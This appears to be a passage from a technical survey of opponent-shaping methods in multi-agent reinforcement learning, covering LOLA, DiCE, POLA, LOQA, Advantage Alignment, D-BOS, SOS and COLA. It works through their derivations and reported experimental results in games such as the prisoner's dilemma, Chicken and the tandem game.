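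Discounting gives late rounds less weight, but the noise still grows faster than in an ordinary policy gradient. The LOLA update then multiplies this matrix by another noisy estimate, ∇₂V₁. This noise helps explain why the original experiments used batches of 4,000 episodes.

### Automatic differentiation with DiCE

The usual code for a policy gradient gives wrong answers when a deep-learning library automatically differentiates it twice. It multiplies the log-probabilities of the actions by the recorded returns, which it treats as fixed numbers. Differentiating this product once gives the correct policy gradient. For LOLA, however, the shaping term vanishes, because the code for agent 2's step contains none of agent 1's parameters.

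A small example in the DiCE paper by Foerster and colleagues shows a related error. A variable x equals 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and the payoff is 1 − θ when x is 1 and 1 + θ when x is 0. The expected payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ², so its second derivative is −4, but the usual code gives −2. Newton's method divides the slope by the second derivative to set its step, and with the correct value it reaches the maximum at θ = 1/4 in one step. With −2, each step is twice as long, so θ overshoots to the same distance on the other side of the maximum and alternates between those two points forever.

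DiCE multiplies each reward by a factor that equals 1 but has the right derivatives. If p is the probability of all the actions that could have influenced the reward, the factor is

□ = exp( log p − stop-gradient(log p) )

The two logarithms cancel, so □ evaluates to exp(0) = 1. The stop-gradient treats the subtracted logarithm as a constant, so the derivative of □ is □ ∇ log p, which is what the policy gradient needs. Because □ remains in the derivative, differentiating again produces the correct next set of terms. Differentiating agent 2's objective once with respect to θ₂ and once with respect to θ₁ gives LOLA's hand-derived estimator.

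Foerster and colleagues proved that the method's estimates of derivatives of any order are correct on average. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 100,000 samples, its estimates of second derivatives had a correlation of 0.97 with the exact values.

The resulting algorithm, LOLA-DiCE, works as follows:

1. Agent 1 makes a copy of the opponent's parameters.
2. It simulates a batch of play against the copy and gives the copy one naive learning step. It can repeat this for as many steps as it wants to look ahead.
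3. It simulates a new batch against the updated copy and differentiates its own return through the whole chain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate with batches of 64 episodes, while the original LOLA did not learn stably from batches that small. One likely source of the improvement is the baseline, which the same experiments found to be important for accurate gradients. The formula for the mixed second derivative cannot explain the improvement, because both methods use the same one. The comparison used only five runs per method. LOLA-DiCE needs a simulator as well as the opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rule.

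DiCE has to use sampled rewards directly, which adds noise. Most modern reinforcement learning reduces such noise with a critic, a learned estimate of the expected return from each state. The agent can use the critic to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action does than the average for that state. A critic's estimates vary less than sampled returns but can be systematically wrong. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) rewrites the DiCE objective in terms of advantages, so a designer can trade noise against systematic error when estimating derivatives of any order.

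### Fitting a model of the opponent

A real opponent will rarely reveal its parameters. Foerster and colleagues therefore had each LOLA agent fit a model to the other agent's observed behaviour. The agent searches for the parameters that make the opponent's recorded actions most probable:

θ̂₂ = argmax Σₜ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ; θ₂)

Here bₜ is the opponent's action in state sₜ. The agent then uses θ̂₂ in place of θ₂ in the LOLA update. Because the opponent keeps learning, the agent repeatedly refits the model to the most recent play. The agent still needs to know the opponent's rewards.

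The experiments used the Coin Game, where taking only coins of one's own colour counts as cooperation. The policies were recurrent neural networks, which can carry information from earlier moves. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters learned to take mostly their own colour, which made up about 80% of the coins they collected. When the agents used fitted models of each other instead, the figure was about 60% and training was less stable. Each condition had ten runs. The code had a bug that gave the red player every coin both players reached at once, so later researchers could not reproduce these percentages exactly.

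Foerster and colleagues attributed the drop to errors in the fitted parameters, since observed actions can never determine a network's exact weights. They gave the example that reordering a network's units leaves its behaviour unchanged. Reordering alone should not matter, because it changes neither the size of a gradient step nor its effect on behaviour, but other redundancies do. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the outputs the same but changes how much a gradient step of a given size alters them.

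### Measuring steps by changes in behaviour

This is the parameterization problem from the previous section, where Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA could fail when they wrote the same policies in different coordinates. Suppose an opponent's log-odds of cooperating are three times its parameter. The slope of the return is then three times as steep as it would be if the parameter were the log-odds themselves, so one naive step changes the parameter three times as much. Each unit of that change moves the log-odds by three units, so the step changes the log-odds nine times as much. A LOLA agent that keeps the same look-ahead rate therefore gives its shaping term nine times the weight.

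The factor of sixteen in the bargaining game arises in the same way. At even odds, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, and squaring that quarter gives a sixteenth.

Zhao and colleagues solved this by changing how the agent measures the size of a step. An ordinary gradient step minimises a straight-line approximation of the loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current parameters. The penalty is the squared distance between the old and new lists of numbers, which depends on the coordinates. Proximal LOLA (POLA) penalises the change in the policy's action probabilities instead. Agent 1 chooses the policy π that minimises

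L₁(π, π₂′) + λ₁ D(π₁, π)

where π₂′ is the policy π′ that minimises

L₂(π, π′) + λ₂ D(π₂, π′)

D measures how much two policies differ in their action probabilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the agent penalises change. The first expression is agent 1's loss after the opponent's response, and the second predicts that response. Every term depends only on how the policies behave, so two parameterisations of the same policies lead to the same new policies if each minimum is unique. LOLA approximates this update by linearising both losses and replacing D with the distance between parameters.

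Finding the exact minimum is usually impractical, so POLA's implementations take many small gradient steps towards it. The table gives the average probability of cooperating for the version that computes the losses exactly, after 20 training runs in the one-round-memory prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used throughout. In "mixed coordinates", adjusting one number also shifts the log-odds in every other state.

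| How the policy is written | LOLA, after mutual cooperation | POLA, after mutual cooperation | LOLA, after only the other defected | POLA, after only the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Neural network | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Mixed coordinates | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

POLA sustains cooperation in all three cases, although its neural-network agents cooperate almost half the time after an opponent defects. The remaining differences between rows come from the approximation, because exact POLA would give the same result in each case.

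For larger games, Zhao and colleagues combined POLA with DiCE. They tested it on the prisoner's dilemma, using recurrent networks that could respond to the whole history of play, and on a Coin Game with a 3 × 3 grid. In the prisoner's dilemma, POLA pairs almost always cooperated, while LOLA pairs often learned to defect. In the Coin Game, POLA pairs scored close to the maximum for cooperation, one third of a point per step, while LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin. POLA agents also defected against a program that always defected, so they had not learned to cooperate with everyone.

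Using a fitted opponent model instead of direct access to the opponent's parameters made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly reduced cooperation in the Coin Game. How much difficulty LOLA has with a fitted model depends on the model's coordinates. In a test with unlimited data about the opponent, LOLA learned to reciprocate when the model was a table or a neural network, but not when the model used mixed coordinates.

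POLA needs far more simulated play than LOLA. In these experiments, each full update used 1.2 million simulated episodes (200 steps, each with three batches of 2,000). One Coin Game run took about a day on a single graphics processor.

### Predicting behaviour from action values

LOLA and POLA both simulate the opponent's next update. *LOQA* (2024), short for learning with opponent Q-learning awareness, predicts behaviour from what each action is worth to the opponent. The action value Q₂(s, b) is the return that the opponent can expect after choosing action b in state s. LOQA assumes that the opponent favours actions with higher values according to a softmax rule:

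π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

The sum is over all of the opponent's possible actions b′. The values depend on θ₁ because the opponent's return from an action depends on how agent 1 responds to it. Agent 1 can therefore change the opponent's predicted behaviour by changing its responses.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let p and q again be agent 1's probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and after it defected, and suppose that the opponent's own later moves don't depend on the history. Defecting gains the opponent one point now. Cooperating raises the chance that agent 1 cooperates in the next round by p − q, and that cooperation is worth two points to the opponent. The difference in value is therefore

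Q₂(cooperate) − Q₂(defect) = 2γ(p − q) − 1

If agent 1 ignores what the opponent does, the difference is −1, and the softmax rule predicts that the opponent will cooperate 27% of the time. If agent 1 plays tit-for-tat and γ is 0.96, the difference is 0.92, and the prediction rises to about 72%. Raising p or lowering q increases the predicted rate of cooperation, and LOLA's shaping term pushes p and q in the same directions.

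The general update follows from differentiating the logarithm of the softmax:

∇₁ log π̂₂(b | s) = ∇₁Q₂(s, b) − Σ π̂₂(b′ | s) ∇₁Q₂(s, b′)

This says how a change in θ₁ affects the value of action b compared with the opponent's average action. LOQA weights it by agent 1's advantage A₁ and adds it to the ordinary policy gradient:

∇₁V₁ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A₁,ₜ (∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁ log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ)) ]

When an action by the opponent turns out well for agent 1, the update makes that action more valuable to the opponent.

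LOQA fits action values for both agents to the recorded play. It estimates ∇₁Q₂ with an ordinary policy gradient in which the opponent's rewards replace agent 1's own. The agent has to see the opponent's actions and rewards, but it doesn't need the opponent's parameters or learning rate, and it never simulates an update. However, LOQA assumes that the opponent responds to changed values immediately and according to the softmax rule. An opponent that learns slowly or misjudges its own action values would violate this assumption.

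### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's update to a product of advantages. They let the softmax use βQ₂ instead of Q₂, where a larger β means that the opponent follows its action values more closely. They also dropped the average that LOQA subtracts, which leaves a shaping term of

β A₁,ₜ ∇₁Q₂(sₜ, bₜ)

The gradient of Q₂ is a policy gradient for the opponent's return, so it is a sum over agent 1's later actions, each weighted by the opponent's advantage A₂ at that time. Every later action by agent 1 therefore picks up a product of an earlier A₁ and a current A₂. Collecting these products for each action gives a modified advantage, in which older advantages count for less:

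A*ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βγ (Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁,ₖ) A₂,ₜ, summing over the earlier steps k < t

The agent then uses A* wherever an ordinary policy-gradient method would use A₁. The added term favours actions that help the opponent if recent play has gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt the opponent if it has gone badly.

A two-round prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. In this example, both players cooperate half the time regardless of what has happened, γ is 1 and β is 2. Compared with a player's average move, cooperating lowers that player's score by 0.5 points and raises the other's by 1, while defecting does the opposite. If both players cooperate in the first round, agent 1's advantage is −0.5 from its own move plus 1 from the opponent's, or 0.5. The table shows how agent 1 then evaluates cooperating in the second round, averaged over the opponent's simultaneous move.

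| First round (agent 1's move first) | Agent 1's advantage in the first round | Ordinary advantage of cooperating next | Modified advantage of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| CD | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 + 2 × (−1.5) × 1 = −3.5 |
| DC | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 + 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| DD | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) × 1 = −1.5 |

Ordinary learning discourages cooperation in every row. The modified advantage encourages it after the opponent cooperated and discourages it after the opponent defected, as in tit-for-tat. With β below 1, the agent would instead learn to defect after mutual cooperation.

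The method needs the opponent's rewards to estimate A₂, and it assumes that the opponent pursues its own return through a softmax over action values. It doesn't need second derivatives or a list of the opponent's possible actions, so it also works with continuous actions. Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's shaping term has the same form, apart from a factor that depends on the probability of the opponent's action. LOLA's update has a similar form under a restrictive assumption about how the opponent's policy is parameterized.

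They also proved that the added term, unlike LOLA's shaping term, is always zero at a Nash equilibrium. Advantage Alignment therefore leaves agents at any equilibrium they have reached, good or bad, so it has to steer them towards cooperation before they reach one.

In experiments with recurrent networks, Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, averaged over ten random seeds. In the Coin Game, it did about as well as LOQA. Its agents cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect could not exploit them. However, later attempts to reproduce both methods' results failed.

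### Adding the opponent's loss to the objective

In Advantage Alignment, the history of play determines whether the agent favours or opposes the opponent's interests. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each agent an explicit weight on the other's loss. Agent 1 minimises L₁ + c₁L₂, and agent 2 minimises L₂ + c₂L₁. An agent is cooperative if its weight is positive and hostile if it is negative.

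In the Tandem game, one player chooses x and the other chooses y, with losses L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y. Selfish players settle where x + y = 1, and each has a loss of 0 if x and y are equal. If each player instead adds the other's loss to its own with a weight of 1, they settle where x + y = 0.5, and equal choices give each a lower loss of −0.25.

A fixed weight is dangerous if the other player doesn't reciprocate. If player 1 keeps c₁ = 1 while player 2 stays selfish, player 1's updates push the sum toward 0.5 and player 2's push it toward 1. With equal learning rates, the sum settles at 2/3, but player 1 keeps lowering x and player 2 keeps raising y, so player 1's loss grows without limit while player 2's falls without limit.

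Qiao and colleagues therefore let each agent learn how much weight to give the other's losses. The agent estimates from past updates how strongly the other's weight responds to changes in its own, and uses that estimate in deciding whether to raise its weight. The agent must know the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients, which is more information than LOQA or Advantage Alignment requires. The agents also no longer pursue only their own returns, so they may cooperate partly because they give weight to each other's losses.

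### Investment under climate risk

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) compares Advantage Alignment with giving everyone's reward equal weight, which seems an obvious way to maximise the total. The comparison uses InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over a century of climate change. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. The standard version has five companies and three investors. When there are several opponents, the Advantage Alignment formula adds up the advantages of all the other agents.

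The standard simulation did not contain much of a dilemma, as strong incentives to invest in mitigation barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that a dilemma arises only if mitigation is effective enough to be worthwhile for the group but not for a single company. They created a dilemma in the full simulation by making mitigation 70 times as effective. The standard setting had been calibrated so that spending $2.3 trillion a year would limit warming to 1.5 °C, so the altered version is a poor guide to actual climate policy.

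Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how much a policy can change in each update. This held even when the PPO agents received extra rewards for supporting mitigation. The Advantage Alignment agents also cut the risk of a damaging climate event in the final year to 0.48, the lowest level possible in the simulation, and spent less on mitigation than the PPO agents that reached the same level. PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did well with up to two companies and two investors but failed to find the best outcome in larger groups, while Advantage Alignment agents kept finding it as the groups grew.

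The training setup favours cooperation. With Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one set of network parameters and all investors shared another, while the PPO agents had separate parameters. Duque and colleagues reported that sharing helped Advantage Alignment and hurt PPO, so they used the better setup for each. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that one company could use the method to shape independent competitors.

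Their explanation for the method's success also relies partly on estimation error. Early in training, agents improve faster than their critics can track, so the average advantage is positive when it should be zero. Let b be the resulting average of the discounted sum of past advantages. The modified advantage then contains the term

βγb × (the sum of the other agents' advantages)

When βγb = 1, this is the term an agent would have if it were maximising everyone's total reward. The bias disappears as the critics catch up, but by then the agents may have moved away from mutual defection. This would help explain how agents reach cooperation even though the method has no effect at an equilibrium. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from a temporary bias towards helping others rather than from influence over their learning.

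### Shaping what others believe

LOLA models an opponent's parameters, and LOQA models its action values. Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS; Sane and colleagues, May 2026) models what other players believe. It is designed for games in which players have hidden roles. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a player is a spy, and that a spy would take a certain action with probability 0.8 and a loyal player with probability 0.2. After seeing the action, the observer should raise its estimate to 80%. If spies took the action with probability only 0.4, the estimate would rise to just 67%. The spy can therefore control what it reveals by changing its policy.

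In general, if bₜ(z) is the observer's current probability for role z, the update is

bₜ₊₁ = softmax( log π₁(aₜ | oₜ, z) + log bₜ(z) )

where oₜ is what the player observes and the softmax runs over the possible roles. This is Bayes' rule in a form that a program can differentiate. D-BOS applies it for k steps and trains a critic to estimate how good the resulting beliefs are for the shaper. It then adjusts the policy towards better ones. The rewards of the game determine whether the agent reveals its role or hides it.

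The theorem that makes LOLA and D-BOS two cases of one method has a short form. If the opponent's internal state h follows the rule hₜ₊₁ = U(hₜ, θ₁), the gradient of agent 1's objective J is

∂J/∂θ₁ + (∇₁h)ᵀ ∇ₕJ

The second part is the shaping term. In LOLA, U is a naive learning step, and in D-BOS it is Bayes' rule. The theorem applies the chain rule. It shows how the methods are related but doesn't guarantee that any of them works well.

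D-BOS assumes that observers reason approximately by Bayes' rule and needs an estimate of what they see, but it doesn't need their parameters or learning rules. Sane and colleagues proved that errors in this estimate accumulate, so the possible error in the gradient grows roughly with the square of k. The possible error also grows when an observer is nearly certain of a role.

D-BOS was tested in three games. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. In Rescue-the-General, one team tries to kill a general before another can rescue him. The third was a four-player Coin Game with hidden roles. D-BOS was compared with PPO and with an earlier method that always rewards deception. The table gives mean win rates for the first two games and mean returns for the Coin Game, with standard errors.

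| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Always rewards deception | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, k = 1, separate estimate for each observer | 0.557 ± 0.048 | not tested | not tested |

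Only the result in the last row is clearly better than PPO's. In that case, the agent estimated separately what each observer could see, which let it mislead opponents while informing its partner. The other gains over PPO are small compared with their standard errors. The drop in Rescue-the-General from k = 3 to k = 5 is in the direction the error bound predicts, but the k = 3 result is too uncertain to confirm it. Sane and colleagues did not compare D-BOS with LOLA or Advantage Alignment, which they considered too computationally demanding to run in these games. They also tested D-BOS only against opponents trained alongside it, so it may work less well against unfamiliar players.

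## Keeping mutual shaping stable and consistent

When a LOLA agent chooses its update, it assumes that the other player will respond with one naive learning step. This assumption is wrong when both players use LOLA. The error does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where pairs of LOLA agents usually learn to cooperate, but in some other games it leaves both players worse off than two naive learners would be.

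### Two players who each expect the other to yield

Letcher and colleagues built the tandem game to show this failure. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push on their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. They move together smoothly only if the two forces cancel out, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

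L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Let s = x + y. The derivative of each rider's loss with respect to its own force is 2(s − 1), so naive learners stop wherever s = 1. The game's matrix of second derivatives has a 2 in every entry, which makes it positive semi-definite, so every point on the line s = 1 is a stable fixed point. The two losses add up to zero everywhere on this line.

Suppose that two LOLA riders start on the line. Written for losses, LOLA's gradient is the direct term minus the position and shaping terms:

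| Part of rider 1's gradient | Value | Value at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2(s − 1) | 0 |
| Position | −4η(s − 1) | 0 |
| Shaping | −4ηs | −4η |

The position term disappears on the line because it depends on the size of rider 2's predicted step, which is zero there. The shaping term remains because it depends on how that step would change with rider 1's force. Rider 1 predicts that each extra unit of its own force will make rider 2 ease off by 2η units, and each unit less from rider 2 lowers rider 1's loss by 2. Rider 1 therefore pedals harder. Rider 2 does the same for the same reason, so neither eases off as the other predicted.

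The total force rises until the three parts add up to zero, which happens at

s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η)

With η = 0.1, this is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. The average of the two losses is s² − s, so it rises from 0 to 16/9 − 12/9 = 4/9. Letcher and colleagues found the same average in 300 training runs and called the behaviour "arrogant".

Other versions of LOLA have the same problem. At η = 0.1, the original update without the position term settles at s = 1.25, and exact differentiation settles at about 1.31. When η is 1/4 or more, riders using all three terms don't settle at all.

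The same behaviour, however, benefits a LOLA rider paired with a naive one. If the two riders have equal learning rates and η is 0.1, s settles at 1.125. The LOLA rider then keeps pedalling harder while the naive rider keeps giving way, so the LOLA rider's loss falls and the naive rider's rises, both without limit.

The damage is greater in Chicken. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, used these payoffs:

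| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Player 1 goes straight | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

The players started from random policies and learned for 100 updates. Pairs of naive learners averaged about 0. LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, close to the best possible score of 1, but pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96. When only one player swerves, the +1 and −1 cancel in the pair's average, so this score implies the LOLA agents crashed about 86% of the time.

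The reason is visible in the gradient. Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of going straight, and let them adjust these probabilities directly. Player 1's expected return is

V₁ = p − q − 100pq

Its naive slope is 1 − 100q, so going straight pays only if the other player does so less than 1% of the time. The position and shaping terms together add 20,000ηp. If the two players start with the same policy, so that p = q, the total slope is

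1 + (20,000η − 100)p

When η is above 0.005, this is positive for every p, and both players learn to go straight. They keep doing so even after crashing, because each still expects that going straight will make the other swerve. A larger crash penalty lowers the threshold for η, to 1/(2C) for a penalty of C instead of 100, because a naive opponent would have a stronger reason to give way.

Exact differentiation doesn't reliably prevent crashes. It prevented them when Willi and colleagues used a look-ahead rate of 0.5, but Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Danger Of Arrogance* that exact LOLA agents crashed at a rate of 25.

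### LookAhead and Stable Opponent Shaping

Since the shaping term moves the players off their fixed points, the simplest remedy is to remove it with a stop-gradient, which gives LookAhead. At a fixed point, every player's gradient is zero, so the predicted steps are zero and so is the LookAhead update. Letcher and colleagues also argued that LookAhead treats the timing more accurately, because an opponent's current step cannot depend on an agent's new parameters, which the opponent cannot see until the next update.

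Letcher and colleagues extended Zhang and Lesser's convergence result for LookAhead from two-player, two-action games to all differentiable games, though only for players who start near a stable fixed point. Let ξ be the list of all players' gradients and H the game's matrix of second derivatives. Let Hₒ be the part of H that links different players, so that each player's own block is replaced by zeros. If α is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate, the joint update is

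θ ← θ − α(I − αHₒ)ξ

Near a fixed point, each update multiplies the players' displacement from it by I − α(I − αHₒ)H. For small α, the displacement shrinks over time if every eigenvalue of (I − αHₒ)H has a positive real part.

The spiralling game, in which one player minimises xy and the other minimises −xy, is a simple example. Its H has eigenvalues i and −i, whose real parts are zero, so naive updates have no component toward the fixed point. Multiplying by I − αHₒ changes the eigenvalues to α + i and α − i, which adds that component. Letcher and colleagues proved that, for small enough α, the real parts become positive at every stable fixed point where H is invertible.

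LookAhead gives up LOLA's main advantage, however, because its agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) therefore keeps part of the shaping term:

SOS gradient = g + pS

Here g is the LookAhead gradient for all players, S is the shaping term with its sign included, and p is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting p to 0 gives LookAhead, and setting it to 1 gives LOLA with all three terms. At every update, the algorithm calculates two limits on p and uses the smaller one.

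The first limit, p₁, keeps the shaping term from cancelling the LookAhead gradient. If the dot product g · S is zero or positive, the two don't conflict and p₁ is 1. Otherwise,

p₁ = min(1, a‖g‖² / |g · S|)

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The combined gradient then satisfies (g + p₁S) · g ≥ (1 − a)‖g‖², so it always keeps some movement in LookAhead's direction. As a result, the players can come to rest only at a fixed point of the game.

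The second limit, p₂, turns shaping off near fixed points. It equals ‖ξ‖² when the length of ξ is below a constant b, which is also between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 otherwise. Squaring the length makes the shaping term shrink faster than the LookAhead gradient as the players approach a fixed point, so close to that point SOS behaves like LookAhead and converges under the same conditions.

In the tandem game, LOLA stops at s = 4/3 because the shaping term S exactly cancels the LookAhead gradient g there. At that point p₁ equals a, which Letcher and colleagues set to 0.5, and p₂ is 1 because the length of ξ, about 0.94, is above their b of 0.5. SOS uses the smaller value, so it halves the shaping term. This leaves half of the LookAhead gradient to move the riders back towards s = 1. SOS reached that line in all 300 of the researchers' runs, with an average loss of 0.

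SOS provably converges to a stable fixed point if the players start close enough to it and the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes that the losses have continuous third derivatives and that H is invertible at the fixed point. From a random start, SOS also has zero probability of converging to a nearby strict saddle, a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part.

These conditions exclude the tandem game. Every entry of its H is 2, so H is not invertible, and the fixed points form a line instead of being isolated. Letcher and colleagues relied on other properties of the game and on their experiments to show that SOS works there. The theorem also assumes that all players use SOS with exact gradients. Because g, S and ξ include every player's gradient, the players share a single value of p. One agent acting alone could not impose that value, and could not calculate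 it without knowing the others' losses.

The theorem also doesn't determine which fixed point the players will reach. The shaping term that drives LOLA players away from a good fixed point can also lead them away from mutual defection, and p₂ turns it off in both cases. Letcher and colleagues therefore set b to only 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, to keep shaping on until the players were very close to a fixed point. With this setting, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did, and its losses were almost identical.

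They also tested SOS on a generative adversarial network that had to reproduce data made of many clusters. Naive learners kept jumping between clusters, and LookAhead took a long time to cover them all. LOLA covered them quickly but often drifted away from the correct solution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, while SOS stayed at that solution.

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) adapted SOS to exact differentiation and showed that the convergence guarantee still holds. But SOS does not remove every harmful effect of mutual shaping. In Willi and colleagues' experiments with high look-ahead rates, SOS agents crashed in Chicken and did not consistently reach the fair split in the ultimatum game.

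### Modelling the opponent as another shaper

SOS limits the effect of LOLA's mistaken assumption without correcting it. A more direct approach is to model the opponent as another LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues tried this with second-order LOLA, which gained nothing against ordinary LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. Second-order LOLA also models a copy of itself incorrectly, because it treats the copy as first-order, and each higher order likewise treats its copy as one order lower than it is.

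Willi and colleagues therefore asked what happens as the order increases without limit. They defined higher-order LOLA by a pair of repeated calculations, where h₁ⁿ and h₂ⁿ are the two players' updates at order n:

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −η ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)

h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −η ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂)

Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is exact LOLA. At each higher order, the derivative passes through the opponent's update from the order below, which adds a shaping term. If the updates converge as the order n grows, each player's model of the other becomes correct in the limit.

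In the tandem game with η = 1, they do not converge. Willi and colleagues proved by induction that each rider's update is

hⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s)

The table shows how much force each rider adds when the two start on the line s = 1, where naive riders would stay still.

| Order | Force added by each rider |
|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 4 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 6 | 252 |

At every order, a rider predicts that one more unit of its own force will make the other rider's update two units smaller, so the predicted total falls by one unit. A rider who expects a large forward push from the other therefore sees a large benefit in pedalling harder to discourage it. A rider at the next order predicts this harder pedalling and pushes still harder in response.

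Repeating the calculation for other values of the look-ahead rate η shows that the sequence converges when η is below 3/8 and alternates between two different updates just above that value. Willi and colleagues' measurements of consistency error agree with this. The error compares the update a player makes with the one it should make given the other player's actual update. Moving from first-order to sixth-order LOLA reduced the squared error from 2.61 to 0.66 at η = 0.3, but only from 12.81 to 12.35 at η = 0.5. The researchers found a similar threshold in every game they examined, though its value varied.

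### Training networks to be consistent

Consistency can also be defined without an infinite sequence. Willi and colleagues call two update functions f₁ and f₂ consistent if, for all parameters θ₁ and θ₂,

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −η ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −η ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)

Each player's update must be the LOLA-style response to the other player's update. If higher-order LOLA and its derivatives converge, the limit satisfies this condition for both players. Solutions can also exist when higher-order LOLA doesn't converge. In the tandem game with η = 1, the condition holds if both riders use −½(s − 2), and also if both use −2(s + 1).

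Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), searches for a solution with two neural networks. Each network takes both players' parameters as input and outputs an update for one player. Training works as follows:

1. Sample pairs of parameters from a chosen region. In games where the parameters are log-odds, Willi and colleagues used the range from −7 to 7, which covers almost all possible probabilities.
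2. Compute the difference between the two sides of each consistency equation, using the networks' outputs for f₁ and f₂.
3. Adjust the networks to reduce the differences, and repeat until the error stops falling.
4. Train the two players in the game itself, using the networks' outputs as their updates.

The networks were small, with at most three hidden layers of 16 units. COLA needs derivatives only up to the second order, whereas each higher order of LOLA adds another order of differentiation.

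The table compares average consistency errors. The last-but-one column uses sixth-order LOLA for the tandem game and fourth-order LOLA for the others.

| Game and look-ahead rate | LOLA | Higher-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 | less than 10⁻¹² |
| Tandem, 1 | 128 | 131,072 | less than 10⁻¹² |
| Matching pennies, 10 | 0.06 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum, 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
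| Chicken, 1 | 2,429 | 46,637 | 0.01 |

COLA did less well in the prisoner's dilemma. At a look-ahead rate of 1, its error was 1.06, much lower than fourth-order LOLA's 381 but far from zero. At a rate of 0.03, its error was 0.16, while ordinary LOLA's was 0.002. At low rates, LOLA's assumption is almost correct, and training a network to approximate the answer adds more error than it removes.

Lower consistency error led to better play in some of the games. In the ultimatum game, only COLA consistently reached the even split at a high look-ahead rate. In matching pennies at a rate of 10, COLA converged while LOLA and SOS mostly did not.

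In the prisoner's dilemma with a look-ahead rate of 1, pairs of COLA agents came close to the best possible total payoff. Their policies resembled a noisy tit-for-tat, whereas LOLA learned tit-for-tat more cleanly, so COLA's greater consistency brought no clear benefit in this setting. At low look-ahead rates, COLA did no better than the other methods in this game or the ultimatum game.

The results in Chicken also show that consistency error predicts behaviour poorly. COLA agents and fourth-order LOLA agents both swerved when the look-ahead rate was high, even though fourth-order LOLA had the largest error of any method tested in that game.

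There is stronger evidence that consistency helps with convergence at high look-ahead rates. In the spiralling game, Willi and colleagues found the only linear pair of updates that satisfies the consistency equations, and they proved that it reaches the origin for any positive η. If the learning rate also equals η, their formulas give these factors for the change in squared distance from the origin at each update:

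| η | LookAhead | LOLA, all three terms | Consistent updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 13 | 53 | 0.062 |

A factor below 1 means the players approach the equilibrium. At η = 0.1, LOLA and the consistent pair do about equally well. At higher rates, LookAhead and LOLA overshoot, and so does SOS, which mixes the two. The consistent players converge faster as η rises, because each correctly predicts that the other will also make a large correction.

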